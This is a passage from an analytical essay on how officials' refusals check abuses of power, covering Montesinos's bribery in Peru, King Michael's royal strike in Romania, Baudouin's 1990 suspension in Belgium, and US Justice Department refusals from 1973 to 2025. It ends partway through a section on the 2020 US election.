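Even without these complications, the prices support only half of the conclusion. Montesinos would not have paid over $3 million a month for television unless he thought it was worth at least that much to him. But a low price doesn't show that a check was worth little. Fujimori could not have stood for a third term if the judges on the elections board had upheld the constitution, so their compliance was worth a great deal. It was cheap because corruptible judges were plentiful and the government could dismiss most of the judiciary. The judges' prices therefore partly reflect the damage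 Fujimori had already done to the courts.

The case of Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, also makes it hard to rank the checks by price. Ivcher later told a reporter that he had refused $19 million in return for a government veto over his news programmes, but judges who were paid far less could help remove him. In 1997, after the channel reported on torture within the SIN and on Montesinos's unexplained income, the government stripped Ivcher, who was born in Israel, of his Peruvian citizenship. Only citizens could own a television channel, and a compliant judge handed control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. The surviving receipts include $5,000 for one judge involved in Ivcher's cases and two payments of $3,000 for another.

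Removing him hurt the government politically, though. People protested noisily in Lima, the country's bishops condemned the decision, and Fujimori withdrew Peru from the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights when it took up the case. McMillan and Zoido think this backlash strengthened the remaining owners' bargaining position, since Montesinos would not want to face it again with every channel.

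### Enforcing bargains without courts

Montesinos put many of these deals in the form of legal documents, though no court would have enforced them. The defecting congressmen each signed a receipt, a letter asking to join Fujimori's party and a "commitment of honour". González Inga's commitment bound him to take instructions directly from its bearer, Montesinos.

An April 2004 draft of McMillan and Zoido's paper includes a full translation of Montesinos's contract with Channel 2. The contract named the channel's owners but called Montesinos only "the Contractor", and he kept the only copy. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1% a day, rising to 5% after a week. For each payment, the channel gave him a letter of credit for the same amount, which he was to destroy once the channel had done that month's work. The document was worthless as a contract, but Montesinos could use it as evidence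 to ruin the owners, since it didn't name him.

The videotapes worked differently, because Montesinos appeared in them too. He made sure the camera caught people accepting the cash, and he told some of them that he was filming. Neither he nor the people he bribed could expose the bribery without incriminating themselves. Mutual blackmail of this kind can hold an illegal bargain together for years. His threat to release a tape was fully believable only if he was about to lose power anyway and had nothing left to protect. The tapes also protected him from the president, who could not safely dismiss a man with proof of how the government worked.

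Montesinos also gave the people he bribed reasons to stay loyal. He usually paid them monthly, so anyone who betrayed him would lose the next instalment, and he often paid more than the minimum they would have accepted. Monthly payments also meant that neither side had to trust the other's promises for more than a few weeks at a time.

Montesinos also used cruder methods than bribery. SIN agents hid cameras in a brothel, and he reportedly used the recordings to blackmail military officers. He claimed to avoid violence because it would do him more harm than good, and he once rejected a subordinate's suggestion to threaten Ivcher with death. But he also ran death squads, whose victims were mostly peasants and students. McMillan and Zoido suggest that he spared prominent people because threatening one of them might have made others unwilling to deal with him.

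The system was vulnerable because it depended on keeping a large archive of tapes secret. Montesinos needed only 61 votes to control Congress, but anyone who could get hold of a tape could expose him.

### The tape that got out

On 14 September 2000, Peruvians saw a video of Montesinos handing $15,000 to Alberto Kouri, an opposition congressman who had switched to Fujimori's side. McMillan and Zoido's draft described the theft of the tape as unexplained, but their published article names Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, Montesinos's trusted bookkeeper. A press note from Peru's Congress, *Es paradójico que Montesinos se manifieste sobre obtención de vídeos* (2004), records Montesinos's complaint that someone had obtained the tape by paying a public official $100,000. If he was right, the tape that ruined him cost less than half of what he may have been spending on judges each month.

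The tape reached two opposition congressmen, Fernando Olivera and Luis Iberico. Iberico had been a television journalist until Channel 9 took $50,000 to dismiss him and a colleague. Montesinos also had informants in their party, but buying some of its members had not stopped the others. A few months earlier, his cameras had filmed one of the party's congressmen taking money, as the Los Angeles Times' *After Fraud, Bribes, Videotapes, Peru Finds Hope in Disclosure* reported.

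Channel N, a small cable news station and the only private television channel that Montesinos had not bribed, was the first to broadcast the tape. *Imágenes de legitimidad* (Reátegui Marchesi 2012), a thesis based on interviews with the station's staff, describes the broadcast. Olivera and Iberico arrived with a recording whose picture and sound were poor. The chief engineer needed three hours to clean it up, but Olivera had called a press conference that was due to start within minutes. The engineer therefore corrected the recording live on air, and viewers saw it at the same time as the reporters at the press conference. Congress interrupted its session to watch.

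Montesinos ordered the other channels to play the story down and warned their owners, "If I am screwed, then so are all of you." Channel N showed the tape over and over, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. Kouri went on television to say that the money was a personal loan, which probably drew more attention to it. The bribed channels then began to show the tape too. McMillan and Zoido suggest that so many people had seen or heard about it by then that the channels could no longer ignore it.

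Two days after the broadcast, Fujimori promised to dismantle the SIN and hold new elections in which he would not stand. Montesinos fled to Panama later that month. By November the opposition had taken control of Congress, according to *Attacks on the Press 2000* (2001), a survey by the Committee to Protect Journalists. On 20 November Fujimori faxed his resignation from a hotel in Tokyo.

### Why Channel N was still free

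Channel N had only tens of thousands of subscribers, and Montesinos may have thought it too small to bother with. He openly scorned *El Comercio*, the newspaper that owned it, because it printed 80,000 copies while Channel 4 reached two million people. He spent nothing on Channel N, though it helped to bring him down. This is another problem with using the size of bribes to measure how well an institution could check his power, since what he paid reflected what he feared.

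He might not have been able to buy it anyway. One family had controlled *El Comercio* since 1898, its finances were sound, and it had a reputation to lose. The government also tried other kinds of pressure. CPJ reports that in March 2000, after the paper accused Fujimori's coalition of forging over a million signatures, prosecutors sought to transfer control of the paper to minority shareholders who supported Fujimori. The government had taken Channel 2 from Ivcher this way, but this time the lead prosecutor dropped the case within weeks. In April the elections board fined Channel N about $84,000 because a guest had quoted opinion polls during a live discussion.

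Channel N's founders had also tried to keep out the habits of the captured media. Reátegui Marchesi found that they recruited mostly students and young reporters because they thought journalists from the established channels were compromised. The new staff had less experience but also fewer ties to the people Montesinos controlled.

### A bought state and an unbought channel

Much of this history supports the capture argument. Montesinos secured a majority in Congress and enough of the judiciary for perhaps $550,000 a month. The television owners were expensive because they had hold-up power, but all five private broadcast channels eventually took his money or favours. Including television, he probably spent no more than about $4 million a month. His bookkeeper estimated that the SIN received $8 million to $9 million a month in 2000, and prosecutors later estimated that Fujimori's government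 had stolen about $600 million in all. Honest judges remained, but the public was unlikely to hear them while Montesinos controlled the main channels and could have the tabloids smear them.

Defenders of the weakest-link argument can answer that Montesinos bought nearly everyone and still lost because of one bookkeeper and one cable station, Channel N. But the bookkeeper and the station stopped him by giving information to a public that could still make the country hard to govern, not by withholding something he needed. Their success therefore offers limited comfort about a state that no longer needs most people's work.

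Exposure could have failed even in 2000. Fujimori was already weak because economic growth had averaged only 1.2% a year from 1998 to 2000 and the rigged election had set off street protests. The tape also showed the bribe being paid, which made it much harder to deny than a newspaper's accusation.

In Ukraine that same year, an opposition politician released secret recordings of President Leonid Kuchma telling officials to harass opponents and manipulate an election. Kuchma controlled the newspapers and television, but transcripts spread online and thousands protested. He waited for the protests to end and stayed in power. In Peru, the channels Montesinos had bribed abandoned him once the tape was out. That may explain the different outcomes, but the two countries differed in too many other ways to be sure.

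## Kings who would not sign in Romania and Belgium

Montesinos needed the help of dozens of politicians, judges and broadcasters, but sometimes the law makes an act depend on one person's signature. King Michael of Romania refused to sign in 1945, as did King Baudouin of Belgium in 1990, and both governments went ahead without the king's signature.

### Michael's strike against the Groza government

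King Michael was 22 when he had Romania's pro-German dictator arrested in August 1944 and took the country over to the Allied side. The Red Army entered Bucharest eight days later. *Steps Taken Towards the Establishment of Soviet Domination over Romania* (Deletant, 2025) describes how the Soviet authorities then took control. In October they made Romania cut its army inside the country to about 10,000 men. In February 1945 Stalin's envoy Andrei Vyshinsky demanded a new prime minister, and on 1 March he told the king that the Soviets' choice was Petru Groza. Michael rejected Groza's first cabinet but gave in on 6 March, after Vyshinsky hinted that Romania might otherwise lose its independence. The United States and Britain were supposed to help supervise the armistice, but a U.S. State Department briefing paper described their representatives as more or less observers.

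Groza still needed King Michael's signature, because Romania had no parliament and bills could become law only as royal decrees. Dudoi (2016), in *The Issue of Regency during King Mihai's Royal Strike (1945)*, argues that this arrangement let the communists prepare their takeover under the king's patronage.

On 2 August 1945, at the end of the Potsdam Conference, Britain and the United States announced that they would sign peace treaties only with recognised democratic governments. Encouraged by this, Michael asked Groza to resign on 20 August. The constitution gave a prime minister no right to refuse, but Groza, backed by the Soviet general Ivan Susaikov, stayed in office. Michael then stopped meeting ministers and signing decrees. Dudoi dates the start of this "royal strike" to just after 21 August, while Zach (1991), in *Quellen zur Minderheitenpolitik Rumäniens 1946*, gives 25 August.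 The strike lasted more than four months.

### How the government managed without him

The government first tried to frighten Michael into signing. On 22 August the war minister warned the king's mother that her son would be locked up for years and declared insane, and then broke down himself. The foreign minister, Gheorghe Tătărescu, passed on threats to depose Michael while secretly assuring him of his support. There was also talk of bringing back Michael's exiled father, Carol II, but American and British diplomats persuaded Portugal and France to keep him out.

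In September the ministers looked for a legal way to take over the king's powers. They considered having Michael declare himself ill, or declaring him absent from the country because he had signed nothing for thirty days, although he was in Bucharest at the time. Dudoi reports that they didn't dare to do either. By the end of the month they were imposing decisions without the king's signature or publication in the official gazette, both of which the constitution required.

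The administration kept working, although the ministers had argued that they needed royal decrees to raise the pay of soldiers and clerks. The pay offices may have wanted a signature, or the government may have wanted the army to blame Michael for its low wages.

In December the Soviets and the Romanian communists prepared to replace Michael with a council of three regents: his aunt Elisabeta, the Orthodox patriarch and the president of the high court. But informers reported that the patriarch and the judge would not serve if Michael was deposed. The patriarch still said he was too old after the Soviet high command visited him. When the war minister consulted senior officers on 17 December, they rejected any kind of regency.

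The government could therefore bypass Michael but could not easily replace him. A regency needed prominent people to lend their names and become as exposed as the king, while unsigned orders only needed many officials to keep doing their jobs. The refusals may not have been very firm, though. Dudoi suspects that the patriarch and the judge were waiting for the result of an Allied conference in Moscow. The same intelligence service had also wrongly reported in October that Michael was about to abdicate.

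During the strike, the chance c that Michael would sign was close to zero, which on its own would have made him a very strong check. But the chance b that the government could manage without him was close to one. If c was 5% and b was 95%, the formula (1 − c)(1 − b) gives him less than a 5% chance of stopping any particular measure.

### What the strike won abroad

Michael's refusal had more effect on foreign governments, because Groza wanted their recognition. Britain and the United States had not recognised his government, and a king openly at odds with his ministers made it harder to present that government as legitimate. At the Moscow Conference of 16 to 26 December, the two countries and the Soviet Union agreed that Groza would take in one minister from each of the two main opposition parties and hold free elections, and that in return he could expect recognition.

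Michael had asked for Groza's removal but got two ministers without portfolio instead. The three powers also agreed to exclude the opposition's leaders. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman)*, the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, instructed his ambassador to leave the two party leaders, Iuliu Maniu and Dinu Brătianu, and a third politician, Lupu, off the list of recommended ministers.

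The governments Michael was relying on had now settled the matter with the Soviets, and he resumed his duties in January 1946. On 8 January Groza promised elections, and by early February Britain and the United States were willing to recognise his government. Groza then delayed the elections until 19 November and claimed 84% of the vote. Records from the Communist Party's own archives, published decades later, show that the results were false. In Someș county, the communists officially won 67.9% of the vote but actually won 22.8%.

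Deletant concludes that the Moscow agreement mainly helped the Western allies hide their powerlessness. It is hard to tell how much the strike contributed to even the agreement's small concessions, since Washington and London had objected to Groza before the strike began. The strike kept attention on the dispute for four months, but nobody was prepared to enforce the promises that ended the strike.

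### The abdication of 30 December 1947

By late 1947, few people who could support Michael remained in public life. The government had imprisoned Maniu for life and dismissed its liberal ministers, and a communist had just taken over the war ministry. When Michael went to London in November for the wedding of the future Elizabeth II, Groza and the communist leader Gheorghe Gheorghiu-Dej hoped he would stay there. He returned on 21 December.

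Nine days later the two men summoned him from his mountain residence at Sinaia to Bucharest and presented him with a prepared abdication document. In Deletant's account, Michael refused, and they gave him half an hour to think. When he refused again, Groza threatened civil war, and Michael signed to prevent bloodshed.

King Michael's guards could not help him. Radio Romania International's *70 years since the abdication of King Michael I* (2018) quotes Milos Pavel, a Royal Guard officer who presented arms as the king left Sinaia at 8:30 that morning. When Pavel reached the guard's Bucharest headquarters at about four in the afternoon, he found his fellow officers disarmed and under arrest. The soldiers at the gate belonged to the Tudor Vladimirescu Division, which the Soviets had recruited from Romanian prisoners of war.

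Accounts of the day disagree on several points. Time's *Rumania Compression*, published within days, reports that Michael set off at 3 a.m. Deletant writes that troops arrived during the meeting, but Michael told a London press conference in March 1948 that they had surrounded the palace before Groza and Gheorghiu-Dej came in.

Accounts of the threats also differ. At that press conference, reprinted in The Guardian's *How Communists forced King Michael out* (2013), Michael said that the two men would hold him responsible for the bloodshed that would follow if he didn't sign in time. In Time's version, Groza warned that thousands would be arrested. Nearly sixty years later, Michael gave a New York Times reporter a more specific account. According to Smith's *Romania's King Without a Throne Outlives Foes and Setbacks* (2007), the communists threatened to kill more than 1,000 students they were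 holding in prison, and artillery faced the palace. Michael's accounts include the students only from 1990 onwards, and his earlier ones describe men with machine guns but no artillery.

The 1948 versions deserve more weight because they are much closer to the event. But in every version, Groza threatened to make other people suffer for the king's refusal. A holder's conscience normally makes capture harder, but Groza turned Michael's into a reason to comply. This kind of threat works well against a single holder, who can't share the blame with anyone else and may be the only person able to prevent the killing.

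The government had already ruled without the king's signature, but it most likely wanted a signed abdication to discourage resistance. The radio broadcast a statement in which Michael appeared to give up the throne willingly so that Romanians could choose a new form of government, and few people will fight for a king who seems to have resigned. Michael declared in London nine weeks later that the document did not bind him, but by then he was in exile and Romania was a republic.

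### Baudouin's 36 hours

Belgian kings sign the laws that parliament passes, and by 1990 Belgians had long regarded this as a formality. That year parliament approved a bill to liberalise abortion. Baudouin, a devout Catholic, refused to sign it, which no Belgian king had done before in such a case. He did not try to stop the law, however. He asked the government of Wilfried Martens to declare him temporarily unable to reign, so that it could take effect without him. The government did this in four steps:

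1. On 4 April 1990 the ministers declared the king unable to reign, using Article 82 of the constitution (now Article 93).
2. The ministers collectively took over his powers as head of state.
3. All of them signed the abortion law.
4. On 5 April the two chambers of parliament met in special session and voted that Baudouin was able to reign again.

Baudouin's suspension lasted about 36 hours. Article 82 clearly applied when a king was seriously ill or a foreign army had captured him. Baudouin was healthy and free, so the ministers had to treat his moral objection as an inability to reign.

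Groza's ministers had considered doing nearly the same thing in September 1945 by declaring Michael ill or absent. The Belgian ministers could use this device because the king had asked them to and an elected parliament wanted the law. Groza had neither advantage, but he had the Red Army's backing, so he did not need a legal device.

Baudouin cooperated, so his case doesn't show how Belgium would have treated a king who fought to block a law. The experience of his father, Leopold III, suggests that such a king would have lost. In March 1950 Belgians narrowly voted for Leopold to return from exile, but opposition in parliament and street protests forced him to hand over his powers to Baudouin that August.

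Bypassing a holder can be justified. If no one could have bypassed Baudouin's refusal to sign, one man could have blocked a law that the people's representatives had passed. A head of state with the power to stop a tyrant this way could also stop a legitimate parliament, which is why many constitutions provide a way around a head of state who cannot or will not act.

### Who acts on an unsigned order

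Both cases suggest that a legally required signature can stop an act only if the people who carry out the act will not proceed without it. In Romania they did proceed. Vyshinsky had ordered the dismissal of over 1,000 magistrates in April 1945, so many of the judges who might have questioned an unsigned decree were already gone. In Belgium the law removed a criminal penalty, and doctors could rely on it only if prosecutors and judges accepted it as valid, which the ministers' procedure gave them a reason to do.

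If software had paid Romania's salaries and machines had guarded its ministries in 1945, Groza's need for Michael would have depended on whose authority the operator had configured them to accept. If an order from the prime minister was enough, the missing royal signature would have made no difference, and no clerks would have been there to notice it and hesitate. The failed regency would also have been easier to arrange. Groza's ministers needed a patriarch, a judge and the generals to accept a new authority, but an operator could have made the machines accept one by changing a setting.

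Automation could also make a signature harder to bypass. If the machines had accepted only decrees with the king's digital signature, and nobody in the government could have changed that rule, Groza could not have ruled by unsigned decree. This protection would have lasted only as long as the rule did, so anyone able to change the rule would have been at least as important as the king.

Such a system would also give a plotter more reason to threaten the king, and a digital signature made under threat is as valid as any other. A delay before the signature took effect would help only if it lasted until the signer was safe. Michael did not leave Romania until 3 January 1948, four days after he signed.

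Davidson and colleagues expect many people to demand that the machines follow the law, but the law would still be difficult to interpret. A cabinet that called a king absent while he sat in his palace would have been lying. The Belgian cabinet's claim that a healthy king could not reign was also a fiction, but the king and parliament agreed to it. A machine that accepted any cabinet's declaration would have obeyed both governments, while one that checked only whether the king was physically able to sign would have rejected both. To tell the two cases apart, a machine would have to establish whether the king had freely consented and whether a freely elected parliament had approved.

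## Replacing US Justice Department officials who refused, 1973 to 2025

Groza could not find three prominent people willing to serve as regents. An American president can replace an attorney general more easily, because he can dismiss the Justice Department's leaders and the law already says who takes over. The department prosecutes federal crimes, including crimes by politicians, so a president may badly want its leaders to take a particular action. In 1973, 2021 and 2025, some of its officials refused to do what a superior wanted, and each time the superior could look for someone else.

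### Two refusals and one phone call, October 1973

In 1973 the Senate would not confirm Elliot Richardson as attorney general until he agreed to appoint an independent special prosecutor to investigate Watergate. Burglars had broken into the Democratic Party's headquarters, and aides of President Nixon had covered up their links to the crime. Richardson chose Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor, and issued a regulation under which Cox could be removed only for "extraordinary improprieties". When Cox learned that Nixon had secretly recorded his own conversations, he went to court for nine of the tapes and won. On Friday 19 October Nixon directed Richardson to tell Cox not to go to court for any more. Cox rejected this at a press conference the next day.

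Richardson's deputy, William Ruckelshaus, described the rest of that Saturday in a speech, *Remembering Watergate* (2009). Nixon's chief of staff, Alexander Haig, told Richardson to fire Cox. Richardson went to see Nixon, refused, and was back in his office before five o'clock. Haig then phoned Ruckelshaus, who also refused. Haig suggested that Ruckelshaus fire Cox now and resign the following week if he was still troubled. Ruckelshaus offered to delay his resignation for a week if Nixon would also delay the firing.

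Haig asked whether Robert Bork was around. Bork was third in command as solicitor general, the official who argues the government's cases before the Supreme Court. Ruckelshaus left the line open and went upstairs to tell Bork that Haig wanted to speak to him. Bork went down, picked up the phone and agreed. Finding a third official after two had refused took about a few minutes.

Bork told Time that he believed a president had the right to dismiss any member of the executive branch. Richardson and Ruckelshaus had promised the Senate to respect Cox's independence, but Bork had taken office before Richardson and had made no such promise. According to a White House paper supporting his later nomination to the Supreme Court, now held by the Reagan Library, Bork also feared that the White House would wreck the department while searching for an official who would obey, because nobody came after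 him in the line of authority.

Richardson and Ruckelshaus, who had both refused the order, also worried about the stability of the government. They urged Bork to comply if his conscience allowed it, which helped ensure that the order was carried out. Richardson talked him out of resigning afterwards. Ruckelshaus said it was unclear what would have happened if Bork had refused.

### How dismissal turns a veto into a search

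When only one person can carry out an order and nobody can replace that person, a refusal stops the order. If the superior can dismiss whoever refuses, the order fails only when every available replacement also refuses, or when the search for someone willing becomes too slow or embarrassing to continue. The result then depends on the person most willing to comply. In 1973, Richardson's principles, however firm, could not change Bork's view of presidential power.

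If each candidate independently has a 30% chance of agreeing, an average of about 2.3 people will refuse before one accepts (0.7 ÷ 0.3), and a superior who can ask ten people will almost always find one who agrees. The Senate had tried to make refusal more likely by extracting promises, but only from the first two people in line.

Repeated searches for a willing official also leave behind people who are, on average, more willing to comply the next time, because those who refuse tend to leave. A superior can speed this up by punishing refusal and rewarding compliance.

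### What followed Cox's dismissal

The White House announced Cox's dismissal and the abolition of his task force shortly before 8:30 that evening, according to an Associated Press report in the Southern Illinoisan (1973). The public reaction was so strong that a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, took office 16 days later, on 5 November.

On 14 November Judge Gerhard Gesell ruled in *Nader v. Bork* (1973) that Bork had acted illegally in firing Cox. The regulation protecting Cox had the force of law and allowed his removal only for extraordinary improprieties, which nobody claimed he had committed. Bork had revoked the regulation three days after the firing and issued a nearly identical one less than three weeks later. Gesell called this a "ruse" to get rid of Cox. The new version added that the president could not have Jaworski removed, even for extraordinary improprieties, unless specified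 congressional leaders broadly agreed. Bork always denied acting illegally, and in the Los Angeles Times' *Bork Defends His '73 Firing of Cox* he maintained that he had done his utmost to keep the investigation going.

Jaworski pursued the tapes as Cox had. Nixon's lawyers argued that courts could not settle a dispute between a president and his subordinate. In July 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument, partly because the regulation gave the special prosecutor the power to contest the president's claims and bound the executive branch for as long as it remained in force. Nixon had to surrender the tapes, which showed that he had joined in the cover-up, and he resigned on 9 August.

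### A replacement already in the room, January 2021

After losing the 2020 election, President Trump wanted the Justice Department to support his false claims of widespread fraud. The acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, refused, but Trump already had a willing replacement in Jeffrey Clark, a lower-ranking official in the department. According to E&E News' *Report details Jeffrey Clark's last-ditch plea to Trump*, which covers the findings of the House committee on the 6 January attack, Clark was the only person at a White House meeting on 3 January who supported his promotion. He told the meeting that he would "conduct real investigations", which he believed would uncover widespread fraud. He had also drafted a letter urging Georgia's leaders to call their legislature into session over the result.

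By then Rosen's refusal mattered little, because Trump already expected it and was deciding whether to work around it. Rosen recalled that Trump opened the three-hour meeting by saying that Rosen was not going to do anything to overturn the election, according to WITF's *Senate report details Trump's efforts to use DOJ to overturn election results* (2021).

Rosen's colleagues changed the decision by threatening to resign if Trump replaced him with Clark. His deputy, Richard Donoghue, and another senior official, Steven Engel, told Trump they would leave. Donoghue and others added that all the assistant attorneys general, who head the department's divisions, would go too. Donoghue asked what would happen if hundreds of people resigned within 48 hours, and Engel warned that Clark would be running a "graveyard". The White House counsel, Pat Cipollone, and his deputy also threatened to quit.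 Even so, Lucas (2021) reports that Trump gave up on replacing Rosen only at the end of the meeting.

Congress certified Joe Biden's victory in the early hours of 7 January, after a mob had stormed the Capitol. The Democratic majority on the Senate Judiciary Committee later concluded that the country had been half a step away from a full-blown constitutional crisis. It is uncertain how far Clark would have got with three days left, since he would still have needed state officials to act on his letter, and Vice President Pence or Congress to act on what those officials did.

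### Why a joint threat is harder to get around

Suppose a president gains 100 points from an order and loses 5 for every resignation. If officials refuse one at a time and the third agrees, he loses 10 points and goes ahead. If 40 people will resign together as soon as he promotes a willing successor, he would lose 200, so he stops. The joint threat works even though the successor is just as willing in both cases, because promoting him would lose the president more than he gains from the order.

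Resignations can also make the order less effective. Clark's letter could influence Georgia only if people there believed it was the Justice Department's considered view. They would have been much less likely to believe that if the department's leaders had just resigned over the letter.

The threat to resign was believable because the administration's political appointees had only 17 days left in their jobs. Trump had even less time to rebuild the department before Congress counted the electoral votes. The officials were also few enough to fit in one office, where each could hear the others commit to resigning.

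BJay Pak, the chief federal prosecutor in Atlanta, acted alone that week and fared worse. Trump wanted to remove Pak, whom he regarded as an opponent within his own party, and nobody had threatened to resign if Pak was removed. Talking Points Memo's *Senate Drops Report On Trump's Use Of DOJ To Stay In Power* describes Pak's forced resignation.

Joint resignations can block proper orders as well as improper ones. In a tribute to his friend Bork, Scalia (2013) described Bork's view that some appointees could rightly resign in protest over Cox's firing, but that the Constitution did not allow all of them to leave and so block a lawful act by the president. This objection has force when an order is lawful, but Gesell had found that the order to fire Cox was unlawful.

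The threat also depends on the president needing the people who would leave. If AI systems could have kept the department's cases moving, hundreds of resignations would have hurt Trump less. The resignations would still have made Clark's letter less credible, at least to readers who cared what the former officials thought.

### The order to drop the Adams case, February 2025

The third episode was a dispute over one prosecution, and nobody was trying to take or keep control of a state. But it shows in unusual detail how officials can obtain a signature when they have the power to replace those who refuse.

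In September 2024 a grand jury charged Eric Adams, the Democratic mayor of New York, with bribery, fraud and soliciting illegal foreign campaign contributions. Adams said he was innocent. On 10 February 2025 Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered Manhattan's federal prosecutors to ask the court to dismiss the case "without prejudice", which would let the department bring the charges again later.

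Danielle Sassoon, who had led the Manhattan office for three weeks, refused. In a letter to Attorney General Pam Bondi, published as *Resignation Letter of Danielle Sassoon* (2025), she argued that the department would be rewarding Adams for an improper offer to help enforce immigration law. She added that keeping the charges available would let the department threaten him if his help disappointed. She wrote that she owed the court honesty and could not make arguments she didn't believe in. She asked for a meeting and offered to resign if Bondi would not reconsider.

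Bove accepted her resignation on 13 February and moved the case to Washington. Five lawyers who worked in or supervised the department's Public Integrity Section, which handles corruption cases, resigned the same day. On 14 February Hagan Scotten, a lead prosecutor on the case, became the seventh person to resign in two days. He said that only a "fool" or a "coward" would comply (RNZ 2025).

### The government's defence

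Bove (2025), in *Letter from Acting Deputy Attorney General Emil Bove III to U.S. Attorney Danielle Sassoon*, argued that Sassoon had no right to refuse. He reasoned that the president is the only elected official in the executive branch and that the Senate had confirmed the attorney general, who supervises every federal prosecutor, so a prosecutor who substitutes her own policy judgment for theirs is not accountable to voters. Bove pointed out that in 2022 a prosecutor from the same office had filed a motion to help carry out President Biden's decision to free the arms dealer Viktor Bout in a prisoner exchange that many people disliked.

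Bove also defended the order to dismiss the charges. He said the investigation had sped up after Adams criticised Biden's immigration policies. He also said the former chief prosecutor who oversaw it had since promoted himself with a website about his cases and an article attacking New York's leaders. Bove argued that the trial date forced Adams to choose between clearing his name before the 2025 mayoral election and taking enough time to prepare. He added that the charges had cost Adams his security clearance, so Adams could not discuss threats to the city with federal agencies. Bove denied any exchange of favours and said that Sassoon had earlier acknowledged this in writing. Adams later swore in court that nobody had promised him anything for agreeing to the dismissal.

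The argument about authority is stronger than the argument about the case. Elected governments set priorities for prosecutors, and few people would want every prosecutor to hold a veto. But Sassoon objected to signing a request that she thought she could not honestly defend to a judge. She did not claim that her superiors lacked the power to seek a dismissal, and her resignation left them free to find someone who could honestly defend the request.

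### An hour to find a signature

On the morning of 14 February, Bove called the remaining Public Integrity lawyers, nearly 20 of them, to a video meeting. Ryan Crosswell, one of the lawyers, recalls in *My Resignation Letter* that they were ordered to choose two of them to sign. Bove gave them an hour. The New York Times' *In Moving to Stop Adams Case, Career Lawyer Sought to Stave Off Deeper Crisis* (2025) describes what happened next, based on interviews with people who knew about the discussion. Nobody mentioned a mass firing, but the lawyers feared one, and some had already written resignation letters.

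After half an hour Ed Sullivan, one of the section's senior lawyers, offered to sign. He wanted to protect his younger colleagues and thought he had less to lose. Years earlier the department had investigated him over misconduct in the failed prosecution of a senator, and although it cleared him, the affair had hurt his reputation. His colleagues debated whether he should sign until the hour had almost run out, and then he decided to do it. Many of them considered it an honourable act.

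The older lawyers in the group also worried that the section's roughly 200 other cases might collapse if everyone left. Trump had backed down in 2021 when faced with resignations that would have emptied the department, but this time the lawyers being asked to sign were more troubled by that prospect than the person asking them. A threat to resign together works only against a superior who wants the institution to keep running. When the staff care about this more than their superior does, the prospect of mass resignation gives them a reason to comply, as it had for Bork.

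The size of the group also made refusal harder. If each of 20 lawyers independently had only a 5% chance of volunteering, there was a 64% chance that at least one would. Volunteering also looked generous, because one person's signature could spare the other 19. Groza had similarly put pressure on King Michael through his conscience, though he threatened bloodshed instead of dismissal. Bove may also have offered an inducement, as RNZ cited an NBC report that he promised leadership positions to lawyers who agreed to file the motion.

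Antoinette Bacon, a supervisor in the department's criminal division, signed alongside Sullivan and gave no public explanation. Bove signed too, and the department filed the motion that evening, four days after his original order. Officials told the Times that he and Bacon could have signed it at any time without involving anyone else. If so, the section could not have stopped the motion even if all its lawyers had refused. Bove probably wanted a career prosecutor's name on the request to make it look more routine.

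### What the judge could and could not do

Federal prosecutors need a court's permission to drop an indictment. The government and the defendant both wanted the case dropped, which left nobody to argue against it, so Judge Dale Ho appointed Paul Clement, a prominent conservative lawyer, to examine the request independently. At a hearing on 19 February, Bove appeared for the government without Sullivan or Bacon, and neither signed any later filing in the case.

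Ho's ruling of 2 April, *United States of America v. Eric Adams* (2025), rejected the government's reasons. He found no evidence that the Manhattan prosecutors had improper motives, and he found the timing of the charges consistent with past practice. He was also unconvinced that the case prevented Adams from helping with immigration enforcement. "Everything here smacks of a bargain," he wrote. Three days after Bove's order, with the charges still pending, Adams had announced that federal immigration officers could operate at the city's Rikers Island jail.

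The judge still ended the case, because a court cannot make the Justice Department prosecute anyone. If one prosecutor tries to drop a case for a bad reason, a judge can refuse and the department can assign another prosecutor. That remedy fails when the department's leadership wants the case dropped, because nobody higher up will assign a prosecutor to continue it.

Ho did change the terms by dismissing the charges "with prejudice", so the department could never bring them again or use them to pressure the mayor. The government had argued that dismissals normally leave the charges open, as Courthouse News reported, but it had not opposed Adams's separate motion for a permanent dismissal. Adams based that motion partly on the publication of Sassoon's letter, which he argued had badly prejudiced his case. Her refusal therefore helped expose the order and also gave Adams an argument for permanent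 dismissal.

The department penalized prosecutors who refused. Bove put Scotten and a colleague on leave and ordered investigations of both men and of Sassoon. The department placed two more prosecutors from the case on leave in March. On 5 February, before the dispute began, Bondi had warned that lawyers who declined to sign briefs because of their personal views could face discipline. Such penalties make it easier to find a lawyer willing to sign next time.

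### Refusal as an alarm

Scotten resigned although he expected Bove to find someone else to file the motion. A refusal like his can still alert judges, legislators and the public to a suspect order. They may then undo it or punish those responsible, even after someone else has carried it out.

The events of 1973 are good evidence that refusals can alert the public. A few days before Cox was fired, Ruckelshaus assured Richardson that Nixon would never go through with it because the American people wouldn't tolerate it. He later remarked that he had been wrong about Nixon but right about the public. Cox had also explained his position to the press on the day he was fired, and his dismissal might have caused an outcry even if Richardson had quietly signed the order. But losing the department's two most senior officials in one evening made it very hard for Nixon to pass the firing off as a routine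 personnel matter.

A refusal can raise an alarm, but someone must also be able to respond. In 1973 the opposition controlled Congress, which could threaten impeachment and insist on a new prosecutor. In 2025 the president's party controlled both chambers, and the main response came from a judge who could expose the government's reasons but could not make the prosecution continue. It also helped that Nixon's order was reversible, because the tapes still existed and Jaworski could take over where Cox had stopped, whereas nobody can now revive the charges against Adams.

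Officials made the joint threat of January 2021 in private, and it stopped Clark's appointment before the public knew about it, so it did not depend on raising an alarm. That matters most when time is short. Ho took 47 days to rule on the Adams motion, and Jaworski took more than eight months to win the tapes. Courts and legislatures can work at that pace against a leader who is slowly dismantling the limits on his office, but a sudden coup may be over before they meet.

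## Officials who refused to change the 2020 US election result

Trump could have put Clark in charge of the Justice Department with a single appointment. But most of the officials who certify and count presidential votes did not work for him, so in 2020 he had to persuade or frighten them. Enough of them refused that Joe Biden took office on schedule. Many were Republicans with careers to protect, and some faced death threats, so their refusal is probably the best modern evidence for the weakest-link argument.

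### From the ballot to the inauguration

Americans elect a president indirectly. Each state's voters choose a slate of electors, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes. After polling day, officials had to act at five points:

1. County boards checked the returns and certified the local results.
2. A state board or official certified the statewide result.
3. The state issued a certificate naming the winner's electors.
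4. The electors met in their own states on 14 December and voted.
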